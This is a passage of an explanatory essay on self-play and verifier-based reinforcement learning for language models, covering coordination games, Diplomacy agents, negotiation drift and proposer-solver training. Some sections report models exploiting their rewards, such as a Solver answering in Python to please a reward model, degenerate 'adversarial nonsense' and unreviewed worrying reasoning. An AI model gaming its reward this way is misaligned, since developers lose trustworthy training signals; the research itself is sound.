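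GRPO resembles a competition in that an attempt gets a positive advantage only if it does better than the group's average, and the advantages in a group always add up to zero. But the attempts never respond to each other, and all of them can earn a reward of 1 by being correct, whereas two chess players can't both win.

A model can outgrow a fixed environment, whereas a chess program playing itself always has an evenly matched opponent. On a standard set of maths problems, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on the easier levels, while its accuracy on the hardest rose from about 55% to 90%. At a success rate of 95%, all 16 attempts at a question would be right 44% of the time, and the model learns nothing from a question when every attempt is right.

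Somebody therefore has to supply harder tasks. DeepSeek took programming problems from online contests and bugs from real software projects, and used generators for some of the logic puzzles. When a contest problem's official tests were unavailable, an older DeepSeek model wrote new tests. The researchers ran these on programs people had submitted, discarding tests that correct programs failed and keeping those that exposed faulty ones. People no longer had to show R1-Zero how to solve a problem, but they still supplied most of the problems and much of what was needed to check the answers.

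A fixed environment also has nothing that searches for the policy's weaknesses. This matters little in arithmetic, where a working solution keeps working, but more in poker or computer security, where an opponent can study the policy and change tactics.

### Whether checkers took the place of self-play

R1-Zero did not play against an opponent, although an interviewer for Latent Space cited it alongside AlphaZero as evidence that models improve more through competitive self-play than through human training. The comparison is understandable because both systems improved through trial and error, without imitating human solutions during reinforcement learning, and could in principle find methods that no person had shown them.

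This suggests a possible reason why self-play never became central to language models. It was appealing largely because it provided unlimited feedback without human judges. For mathematics and code, a checker provides the same kind of feedback and directly rewards the skill the developer wants. Winning an argument about a theorem is at best an indirect sign of being able to prove it. Once developers had a direct reward that worked, they had less reason to build an opponent.

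The argument explains a good deal, but a checker replaces only part of what a game supplies. The rules of Go determine who won and also make self-play possible, which provides an endless series of suitable challenges, whereas an answer key only shows whether an answer is right. Noam Brown still counted self-play as a missing piece nine months after R1, so he did not treat RLVR as a complete substitute. The argument is also inferred from what the two methods do, not from a record of why any laboratory chose one over the other.

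DeepSeek also tried another part of AlphaZero's method, its tree search. The researchers had the model divide its answers into marked steps, used a value network to guide a search over possible continuations, and trained both the model and the value network on the results. They ran into both problems that Jang describes, because there were too many possible continuations and the value network was hard to train. When they limited how many continuations the search tried, it could get stuck on mediocre solutions. Search could still improve answers after training, and DeepSeek cautions that its own failure doesn't show the approach can't work. For R1, though, reinforcement learning on complete attempts was simpler and more successful.

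### Tasks without a checker

If this training depends on a checker, it should struggle on tasks that have none, and DeepSeek's experience supports that. DeepSeek found it could reliably score reasoning tasks with fixed rules or with a language model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The comparison model works best when the correct answer is a phrase or a sentence. For writing and open-ended questions, DeepSeek relied on examples made with human help and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

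*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) likewise describes its method as best suited to controlled environments where a program can verify the outcome. Its researchers hope to add rewards for natural dialogue and following company policies, but their evidence so far comes from a preliminary experiment on retail tasks.

Brown disagrees that reasoning models are confined to such domains, a claim he said he often hears, even from established researchers. He told Latent Space that OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, was an "existence proof" to the contrary, because the models did extremely well even though there is no simple test for the best possible report. He argued that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, and that a measure of success can be useful even if it is subjective.

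Brown's example is good evidence against the claim that models can only become good at tasks with exact checks. It is weaker evidence of how they become good at tasks without them, because he didn't explain in his answer how OpenAI had scored reports during training. At least two explanations are possible. The model may have learned to search and reason on questions with known answers, then applied those skills to reports. Or people or models may have graded its reports directly.

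R1's training provides a small test of the first explanation. In one stage, reinforcement learning focused on reasoning raised its AIME score from 59% to 74%, but its AlpacaEval score only from 50.1% to 55.8%. The final stage, which included preference rewards, raised its AlpacaEval score from 62.1% to 87.6%. Judging by these model-graded scores, skills from checkable tasks carried over only a little to general requests. Training on checkable tasks may help more with research reports, which depend heavily on finding and combining facts.

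The second explanation has published precedents. *RubricEM* (2026) notes that research reports have no exact verifier and uses rubrics to give feedback on separate stages of the work. It also trains the model to write reflections on finished attempts, rewards them according to how useful a judge finds them, and keeps selected ones to guide later attempts. This is still single-agent reinforcement learning, with a judge instead of an answer key.

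Rubrics work less well for tasks where success depends on how someone else responds. A judge can check whether a negotiating message is clear, polite and consistent with the seller's instructions, but it can only guess whether the buyer would have accepted a higher price. Finding out requires a buyer in the training environment, and if that buyer is another learning model, what counts as a good message changes as the buyer learns.

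## What self-play learns when players must cooperate

Two copies of the model could learn to negotiate by practising together, one as buyer and one as seller, but they may end up able to bargain only with each other. In two-player zero-sum games, minimax play protects a policy against every opponent, including those it never faced in training. When players gain by cooperating, a policy's score depends on whether its partner shares its habits, and nothing in self-play pushes those habits to match people's.

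### Why separately trained partners can fail together

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and collide otherwise.

| | B steps left | B steps right |
|---|---|---|
| A steps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A steps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a policy steps left with probability q. When it plays with a copy of itself, stepping left scores q on average and stepping right scores 1 − q. At q = 0.5, neither side is better. If a few lucky attempts push q up to 0.51, left scores slightly more than right, so reinforcement learning raises q again, and the policy ends up always stepping left. In a second training run, early luck may lead the policy to always step right instead. Each policy then scores a perfect 1 with its own copy, but the two score 0 with each other, whereas two untrained policies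 that step at random would average 0.5.

Both conventions are Nash equilibria, so the developer faces a problem of equilibrium selection, meaning which of several equilibria the players end up in. This matters much less in two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game whatever the opponent does, so strategies from different equilibria work just as well against each other. But in the corridor, a player trained to step left collides with one trained to step right. More training doesn't help, because both policies already get the highest possible score in self-play.

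The corridor also has a minimax strategy, but it is a poor one to aim for. A player who steps left half the time averages 0.5 points whatever the partner does, which is half of what a shared convention would earn.

A partner's mistakes can also lower a program's score, whereas an opponent's mistakes can raise it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give an example of a competitive game in which a program plans for a score of 3 but gets 7 because the human opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the program expects the person to make the best move and aims for 8, but gets 1 when the person errs.

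### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two chefs share a kitchen. The chefs put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it in a dish to earn a shared reward of 20 points. The researchers built five kitchens. Some were so cramped that the chefs easily got in each other's way, and in one, neither chef could serve a soup alone.

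Some agents trained by self-play, others with a changing population of agents, and a third group with a model of human play. That model had learned to imitate recordings of people playing together, about 16 for each kitchen. The researchers set aside half of the recordings to build a separate simulated person for testing. The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves, but with the simulated person they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. The agents trained with the human model did much better with the simulated person.

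The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the two in the remaining kitchens. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around the other agents' habits, which the simulated person could not do.

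Some of those habits were conventions like the ones in the corridor. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected players to move in a particular direction for each task, and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only the top one, and sometimes waited for its soup while the person filled the other.

The experiment doesn't fully establish that the human model helped because it resembled people. The model also behaved more randomly than a self-play partner, so it may have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because population training should have had the same benefit and didn't.

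### Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players can see each other's cards but not their own. They work together to build five stacks of cards in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can use a hint to tell a partner which of the partner's cards have a certain colour or number. Partners who share a convention can get more out of a hint than its literal content. For example, "red" could mean "play your newest card".

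In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random seed. They tested each agent by pairing it with a copy of itself and with the other agents trained by the same method.

| Training method | Score with its copy | Score with separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
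| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The ordinary self-play agents had developed incompatible codes, although the four methods look equally good when judged only by their self-play scores. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took it as an instruction to play the second.

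Other-play prevents some of these codes from developing. Renaming the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game, so in training each player sees the colours shuffled in a different way. A convention about red cards then stops working, because the partner may see those cards as blue. Formally, other-play looks for the policy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged and J is the average score of the two policies together.

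Hu and colleagues explain the effect with a game in which two strangers must pull the same one of ten levers without talking. A match is worth 1 point on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the other. Self-play settles on one of the nine, and a separately trained partner will have picked the same one only a ninth of the time. Other-play chooses the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both players can identify without an agreement. In the corridor, though, only the labels distinguish left from right, so other-play can't average more than 0.5, and a newcomer has to learn the local custom.

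Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with an agent trained with other-play and the extra prediction task, and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent, which had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Separately trained agents can therefore work well together and still be poor partners for people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how well methods of this kind work when implementation details change.

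### Diplomacy without messages

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. A player needs 18 centres to win alone, which is almost impossible without allies. If nobody wins, a common scoring system divides the square of each player's centre count by the sum of everyone's squares. The seven scores always add up to 1, but two allies can both gain at the others' expense, so the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games does not apply.

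Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, used no human data to train DORA, an agent that plays Diplomacy without exchanging messages. As in AlphaZero, a policy network learned to imitate the results of a search, but DORA's search looked for an approximate equilibrium among the players' possible orders. Its value network learned from the estimated value of that equilibrium, whereas AlphaZero's learned from the final result of the game. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy that has the same map and almost the same rules as the standard game.

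In the seven-player game, an agent trained on human data did extremely badly when playing with six copies of DORA, and a single DORA did poorly when playing with six agents trained on human data. Each was like a person who steps left in a corridor where everyone else steps right. Bakhtin and colleagues called these results the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has multiple equilibria.

Starting from human play didn't solve the problem. The researchers also trained a version of the agent by self-play, beginning with a network that had learned to imitate people, but this version drifted away from human moves as training continued.

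### Keeping the policy close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL, which keeps comparing the agent's policy with human play. Player i tries to maximise

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ × D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is the player's expected score, πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. The anchor policy τᵢ was trained to imitate people. The last term is the KL penalty from RLHF, with the anchor as the reference model and λ in place of β. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy therefore has the same form as in RLHF. Each action's probability is proportional to its probability under τᵢ times e^(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score.

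Suppose people in a certain position support their ally 90% of the time and attack 10% of the time. Supporting has an expected score of 0.30 and attacking 0.35. With λ at 0.1, the agent attacks 15% of the time, and with λ at 0.01 it attacks 94% of the time. As λ approaches zero, human habits stop affecting the agent's choice and its attack rate approaches 100%. In a real game the expected scores also depend on what the other players do, so the algorithm calculates all the players' policies together over many rounds.

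The penalty makes the judge harder to exploit in RLHF, and in Diplomacy it keeps the agent's moves close to those human allies expect and understand.

With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as accurately as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. A slight bias toward human moves therefore made the agent stronger, at least among human-like players. DORA's most likely order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

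Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) built the method into self-play in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Their agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as following human habits to varying degrees. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it can predict ordinary human play without having to copy it.

The researchers tested four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent. An average player would score about 14%.

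| Agent | Training | Average score with people | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to human play | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a looser anchor | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The margins are one standard error. Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be luck, but its lead over BRBot is smaller than one standard error. So the tournament shows the value of human data more clearly than the value of combining it with self-play. The evidence for self-play comes mainly from games among artificial agents, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

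### Cicero

In full Diplomacy, players negotiate privately between turns, and nothing binds them to keep their promises. Meta's agent Cicero played this version in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how Cicero separates planning from writing. A planning module uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player will do, and chooses Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then writes messages that fit the planned moves, and filters remove those that are nonsensical or strategically harmful.

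Self-play trained the functions that the planner used to evaluate moves, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. The language model learned by predicting messages from 40,408 human games. It received no reward for winning, so training did not push it to replace English with a private code. The plans still influenced its messages. Experts judged 93% of its messages consistent with the planned moves, compared with 76% when the model was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

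Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This showed that self-play can contribute to an agent that cooperates with people, but Cicero's planner made the strategic decisions, so the result is not evidence that a language model can learn to negotiate through self-play.

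Brown, who worked on both DORA and the human-anchored agents that followed, learned the limits of minimax play from Diplomacy. He told Latent Space that minimax play is too defensive outside two-player zero-sum games, and that self-play there can lead to "really weird behavior". He used to think that an agent needed an explicit model of the other players, as Cicero had. He now thinks, though he didn't present this as an experimental result, that models develop this ability on their own if they become capable enough. If he is right, a future model might work out a partner's conventions during a game and adapt to them without a separate planner.

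### Negotiation and language drift

Rewarding a model for its deals does not directly train it to keep writing normal English. Suppose one copy starts writing "book book" to ask for two books, and the other copy learns to interpret it. They still reach the same deals, so their reward doesn't fall. If the shorter message also makes mistakes less likely, the reward rises and training reinforces the code. The code would confuse a human negotiator, but no humans take part in the training games. Researchers call this gradual change "language drift".

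Lewis and colleagues encountered the problem in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). They collected dialogues in which pairs of people negotiated how to divide books, hats and balls, and trained agents on these dialogues. Agents that trained to maximise their own score negotiated much better than agents that only imitated the dialogues. But the researchers left making the messages more varied without diverging from human language to future work. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) cites this work as evidence that self-play can make models drift from language people understand, even if they start from natural language.

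Liao and colleagues' own results were more encouraging. They used the same game with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already fluent in English. Each player knows only how much they themselves value each item, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If X and Y are the values of the items the two players receive, the first player's reward is

R = X + λY

This λ sets how much the other player's result counts toward a player's own reward, and is unrelated to the λ in piKL. At 0 only the player's own items count, at 1 the game is fully cooperative, and at −1 it is zero-sum.

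In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average rewards, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They also collected 1,175 games between models and people.

| Game | Self-play, before | Self-play, best after training | With people, before | With people, best after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
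| Own items only | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Fully cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Scores rose by a factor of 14 to 17 in self-play and 2.5 to 6 with people. The improvement with people complicates the pessimistic view, because the model had practised only with copies of itself. DORA had to invent its own conventions, whereas GPT-3.5 already had those of English and kept enough of them for people to understand it. GPT-3.5's vocabulary even grew in the cooperative game.

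The gains look less impressive given how badly the model started. Before training, it reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games. The other games often failed because it invented items or made proposals that didn't match. When each player was scored only on its own items, training raised the agreement rate to 96.4%. But the average score in games that ended in agreement was about 6 points both before and after training, so the model had learned to complete the game but not to get better deals. Liao and colleagues also found no sign that it had learned negotiation tactics.

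When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human negotiations from the original dataset, it scored 4.8 with people, almost the same as the best score from self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play after this training raised the score to 5.7.

Self-play did not help in the zero-sum version, where theory might seem to favour it most. Models reached more agreements with copies of themselves but did no better against GPT-4. This doesn't contradict the minimax theorem, because a player can guarantee at least 0 by refusing every deal that favours the other side, and two careful players have nothing to gain from talking.

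The study doesn't settle the main worry about self-play. Ten rounds may be too few for serious drift, and scores with people in the cooperative game had already begun to fall before the tenth. The researchers didn't pair separately trained models with each other, so they couldn't tell whether the models had developed incompatible habits. They also didn't train a stronger model through self-play. Without this training, GPT-4 scored 4.3 and 8.8 with a copy of itself in the two games, so it had far fewer basic errors to correct.

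### What would reduce the problem

Developers can train a policy with more varied partners. One method, fictitious co-play, starts several self-play runs from different random seeds and saves copies at different stages, so the policy's partners vary in both skill and habits. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a generative model on simulated or human players and uses it to produce new partners. In a repeated corridor game, a policy trained with both left-steppers and right-steppers would have to adjust to what its partner did.

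Training with varied partners helps only if their habits include those of real people. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents to play Hanabi, but the agents still failed with partners from outside that population. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that even models trained on human Overcooked games didn't cover the full range of the players' behavior. Tests with simulated people may therefore miss some failures.

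Other researchers change the game or the learning rule. Carroll and colleagues suggested training one agent on many kitchens, so that it could not rely on habits that work in only one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied kitchens with varied partners. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) starts with Hanabi agents that use no conventions and builds up from there. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 points with copies of themselves but 17.36 with separately trained agents, while the gap for off-belief learning was much smaller.

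A language model already has many human conventions from pretraining, and a KL penalty can help preserve them during self-play. But a penalty strong enough to keep the model from drifting away from those conventions may also keep it from finding better strategies than people use. Developers would still need to test the model with people, since self-play scores can't be used to detect a private code.

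Paying people to play with a model is affordable for testing but not for training on AlphaZero's scale. Liao and colleagues paid about 60 people an average of $37.50 each, or roughly $1.90 per game. At that price, matching the 5,000 games their model played in ten rounds of self-play would cost less than $10,000. Matching the 44 million games that AlphaZero played to learn chess would cost about $84 million.

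## Self-play in which the model sets its own tasks

Copies of a model that bargain with each other can develop habits that nobody else shares. The risk is smaller if one copy sets a problem and another solves it, because a program can often check the answer against something outside the game. This proposer-solver training could also produce new questions that get harder as the model improves, which a fixed set of questions can't do.

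In each round, the model is prompted to act as a proposer and write a task. A checker, such as a program that runs code, rejects tasks that make no sense and works out the right answer where it can. A solver, which is either another copy of the model or the same copy with a different prompt, then attempts the task several times. The solver earns a reward for each right answer, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to train both the proposer and the solver.

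### The multiplication objection

In chess, a model beats a copy of itself by playing better chess, but a model that proposes tasks can beat the model that solves them in less useful ways. Noam Brown told Latent Space that if one model is rewarded for posing difficult questions and another for answering them, the first could pose 30-digit multiplication problems. These are very hard for a language model, but getting better at them is not the progress developers want.

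Suppose the proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate. The proposer then receives 0.5 for a question the solver gets right half the time, and 1 for a multiplication so long that the solver always gets it wrong. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the proposer towards long multiplications. Once it generates nothing else, the solver always fails and so learns nothing.

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. As long as the solver cannot multiply such long numbers, neither player can gain by changing its behaviour. Self-play has reached a stable but useless outcome, and the stability is what the theory predicts.

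### Paying for the right difficulty

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, changed the proposer's reward to 1 − s, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but the proposer earns nothing if s is 0 or 1. *R-Zero* (2025) describes a similar loop in which, according to Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, the reward is 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, which is highest when s is 50%.

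For a solve rate of 25%, the reward is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 in Absolute Zero and 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 under R-Zero's formula.

| Solve rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero's reward differs from the zero-sum reward only in giving the proposer 0 for tasks the solver never solves. This removes the incentive to set tasks like 30-digit multiplication. It also gives 0 for tasks the solver always solves, but that rule changes nothing, because the zero-sum reward for those tasks is already 1 − 1 = 0.

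The table makes it look as if Absolute Zero's proposer should write tasks that the solver almost never solves. But the solve rate comes from a limited number of attempts, and on a very hard task they will often all fail. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ

The first part is the average of 1 − s. The second part removes the cases with no successes, where the reward would otherwise be 1. With eight attempts, the average reward is 0.07 when p is 1%, 0.65 when p is 25% and 0.50 when p is 50%. It peaks when p is about 26%, so the proposer gets the highest average reward from tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts, the peak would move to about 6%.

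R-Zero's preference for 50% also has a rationale, since the solver's results vary most there and so provide the strongest training signal. Chae and colleagues tried this reward in Absolute Zero's code, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They conclude that R-Zero's gains must come mainly from other parts of the system. The test covers only one system, but it suggests that the exact shape of the reward matters less than excluding trivial or impossible tasks.

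Both formulas can reward pointless tasks. A proposer could set multiplication problems with just enough digits that the solver fails three times out of four, and add a digit whenever the solver improves. It would keep earning a high reward while the model improved only at multiplication. Absolute Zero discourages this in its prompts by showing the proposer some of its earlier tasks and telling it to propose something different. The reward still depends only on difficulty, so it addresses only part of Brown's objection.

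### Absolute Zero

Every task in Absolute Zero involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might add up the even numbers in a list, so that the input [1, 2, 4] returns 6. In a deduction task, the solver gets the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that works, so [6] would be as good an answer as [1, 2, 4]. In an induction task, it gets a few inputs with their outputs and a short description, and has to write a program that also returns the right output for inputs it was not given.

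Python runs the proposed programs and produces the answers, so the proposer doesn't have to supply them. The system rejects programs that crash, use risky packages or give a different result when run again. Zhao and colleagues supplied one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and say that the model could have started without it.

They compared their models with models trained on questions collected by people. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The table shows each model's average score on three programming tests and its average score on six maths tests. The last column is the average of those two scores.

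| Training | Starting model | Collected questions | Code | Maths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Standard | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Standard | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| None | Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder-Rule | Coder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

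Starting from the standard version of Qwen2.5, Absolute Zero finished 1.8 points behind Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model, which started from the same version. That is impressive, because Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on 57,000 maths questions and Absolute Zero used none. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their Coder model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero by 1.8 points, but that lead partly reflects a better starting model.

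More surprisingly, the Coder model's maths score rose by 15.2 points, although it practised only on programming tasks it set itself. Models trained on collected programming questions gained an average of only 0.65 points in maths.

The method helped larger Coder models more, raising the average score by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on collected maths questions. The Llama model also sometimes wrote worrying reasoning, which Zhao and colleagues call the "uh-oh moment". Nobody reviews the tasks in this kind of training, so a developer might notice such behaviour late.

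### Planting bugs in real software

Using real software is another way to answer the multiplication objection. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes agents that create bugs in existing software projects and then learn to fix them. Restoring the original code would fix any planted bug, so every task has at least one solution. The tasks also resemble work that people pay for, although bugs that are easy to plant may differ from the ones programmers make by accident.

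The method needs the projects' source code and a sealed-off environment to run it in, but people don't have to write bug reports or tests for it. On SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two benchmarks of real software problems, the agents improved steadily and outperformed agents trained on human data throughout training. The researchers call the results early. The method replaces human-written tasks, but it still depends on human work, because people wrote all the software the agents practised on.

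### Training without an exact check

R-Zero doesn't need a program to check the answers. It trains the proposer, called the Challenger, separately from the solver. The solve rate in the Challenger's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that match the solver's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Training with R-Zero raised the score of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters by 6.49 points on maths and 7.54 on general reasoning.

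Agreement is a useful substitute for correctness only while the model is right more often than not. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one. If the solver is right 60% of the time, the majority answer from nine attempts will be right 73% of the time, so training on it usually helps. If the solver is right only 40% of the time, the majority answer will be wrong 73% of the time, and training on it will usually reinforce the mistake. A program that checked attempts against the right answer would reward the right ones in both cases. Relying on agreement also weakens the Challenger's reward, because the Challenger gets the full reward even when the solver splits evenly between two wrong answers.

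*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, applied self-play to general requests, such as explaining something or giving advice. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, acted as both Challenger and Solver, and a separate reward model scored the answers. In the simplest version, LSP-Zero, the Challenger's reward was the negative of the Solver's average score, which is the zero-sum game that Brown warned about. A KL penalty discouraged the Challenger from writing meaningless strings that would get the Solver a low score.

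In some experiments the game still degenerated into what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when that was clearly unhelpful. The researchers therefore had the original model rate each exchange from 0 to 7 on criteria such as whether the request was clear and the answer useful, and added this rating to both players' rewards.

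Suppose answers to a nonsensical request score 2 on average and answers to a sensible one score 5. The zero-sum reward gives the Challenger −2 and −5, so it learns to write nonsense. If a quality rating is added to both players' rewards, 1 for the nonsensical exchange and 6 for the sensible one, the Challenger's totals become −1 and +1, and it learns to write the sensible request. The game is no longer zero-sum, because both players gain from a good exchange.

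Kuba and colleagues then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval. They say the original model would win a third of comparisons with itself, because another third would be ties.

| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| GRPO on existing requests | 40.9% |
| LSP-Zero | 40.1% |
| Language Self-Play with quality ratings | 40.6% |
| GRPO, then LSP-Zero | 40.0% |
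| GRPO, then Language Self-Play with quality ratings | 43.1% |

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, self-play alone only matched training on existing requests, although the paper's original abstract says that it improves models more effectively than "data-driven baselines". The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference drops that claim and adds tests on maths and coding. Adding self-play after GRPO brought a gain but worsened performance on Koala, a set of typical chatbot requests, probably because the Challenger favoured neat, structured requests.

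One exchange also shows how a weak judge limits this method. After 1,000 rounds, the Challenger asked for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only the air in a scuba tank. The Solver warned that this might be impossible but produced a design anyway. It stated that the pressure at that depth is about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, when it is actually about 11 times. A judge that rewards clear and well-organised answers may miss such an error, and nothing else in the training would catch it.

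"Zero data" therefore means no human supplied the tasks. All of these systems start with a model pretrained on human text, and most rely on something outside the model to score the answers.

| System | What scores the answers | What people supplied besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Running the code | Python, three types of task, one example |
| Self-play for software repair | Running the code | Real software projects |
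| R-Zero | Agreement among the solver's answers | No tasks or labels |
| Language Self-Play | A reward model and the original model's ratings | The reward model and the rating criteria |

### Whether the gains stop after a few rounds

Before reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 appeared, sceptics argued that a language model could not improve itself the way AlphaZero did. They thought a model trained on its own answers would improve for two or three rounds and then stall or get worse, because those answers add no new information. The shrinking gains of SPIN fit this pattern.

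The extreme case is model collapse, in which rare words and ideas disappear over many generations of models trained on earlier models' outputs. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of a model's outputs, and a new model trains only on a random sample of 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that the sample will not contain the phrase, in which case the new model has no examples to learn it from.

The web essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* replies that real training doesn't work like this, because developers never discard all real data and train only on random outputs. A selected output carries more information than a random one, and picking the best of 1,024 answers can add up to 10 bits. Outputs can also store the results of computation. A model that learns from the best of many attempts can later produce an answer of that quality on the first try, even though it has learned no new facts about the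 world. The essay says this kind of improvement becomes unlimited only with something like the game tree in chess, which lets a system correct its own consistent errors by using more computation.

By that reasoning, R-Zero should stop improving sooner than Absolute Zero. Voting can remove a model's random errors but not its systematic ones, whereas running code in Python exposes errors even when the model is confident. The published results don't test this directly, since the two systems used different models and tasks.

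Absolute Zero's results are mixed on whether progress stops. On tests of predicting programs' inputs and outputs, the skill it trained most directly, the 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off, while the larger models were still improving after 200 steps. Chae and colleagues then compared 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder, so the proposer had not run out of difficult tasks, at least in that run.

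The same researchers doubt that the solver was learning anything new. They compared trained and untrained models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Suppose an untrained model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 60% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each problem, training raises the average success rate from 3.5% to 30%. With 100 attempts at each, the average falls from about 93% to 50% because the trained model can no longer solve the second problem.

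Chae and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on programming and maths tests. The self-play models did better than the untrained models with few attempts but worse with many. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that self-play destroyed any abilities, but it also gives no sign that self-play created new ones.

They also argue that self-play can never exceed the original model's abilities, because it cannot reward a solution the model never writes. This is reasonable as a description of practice but weaker as a permanent limit, since a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, and learning easier tasks may make solutions to harder ones more likely. AlphaZero's untrained network would almost never have played a whole game of master-level chess, but training gradually brought it to that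 level.

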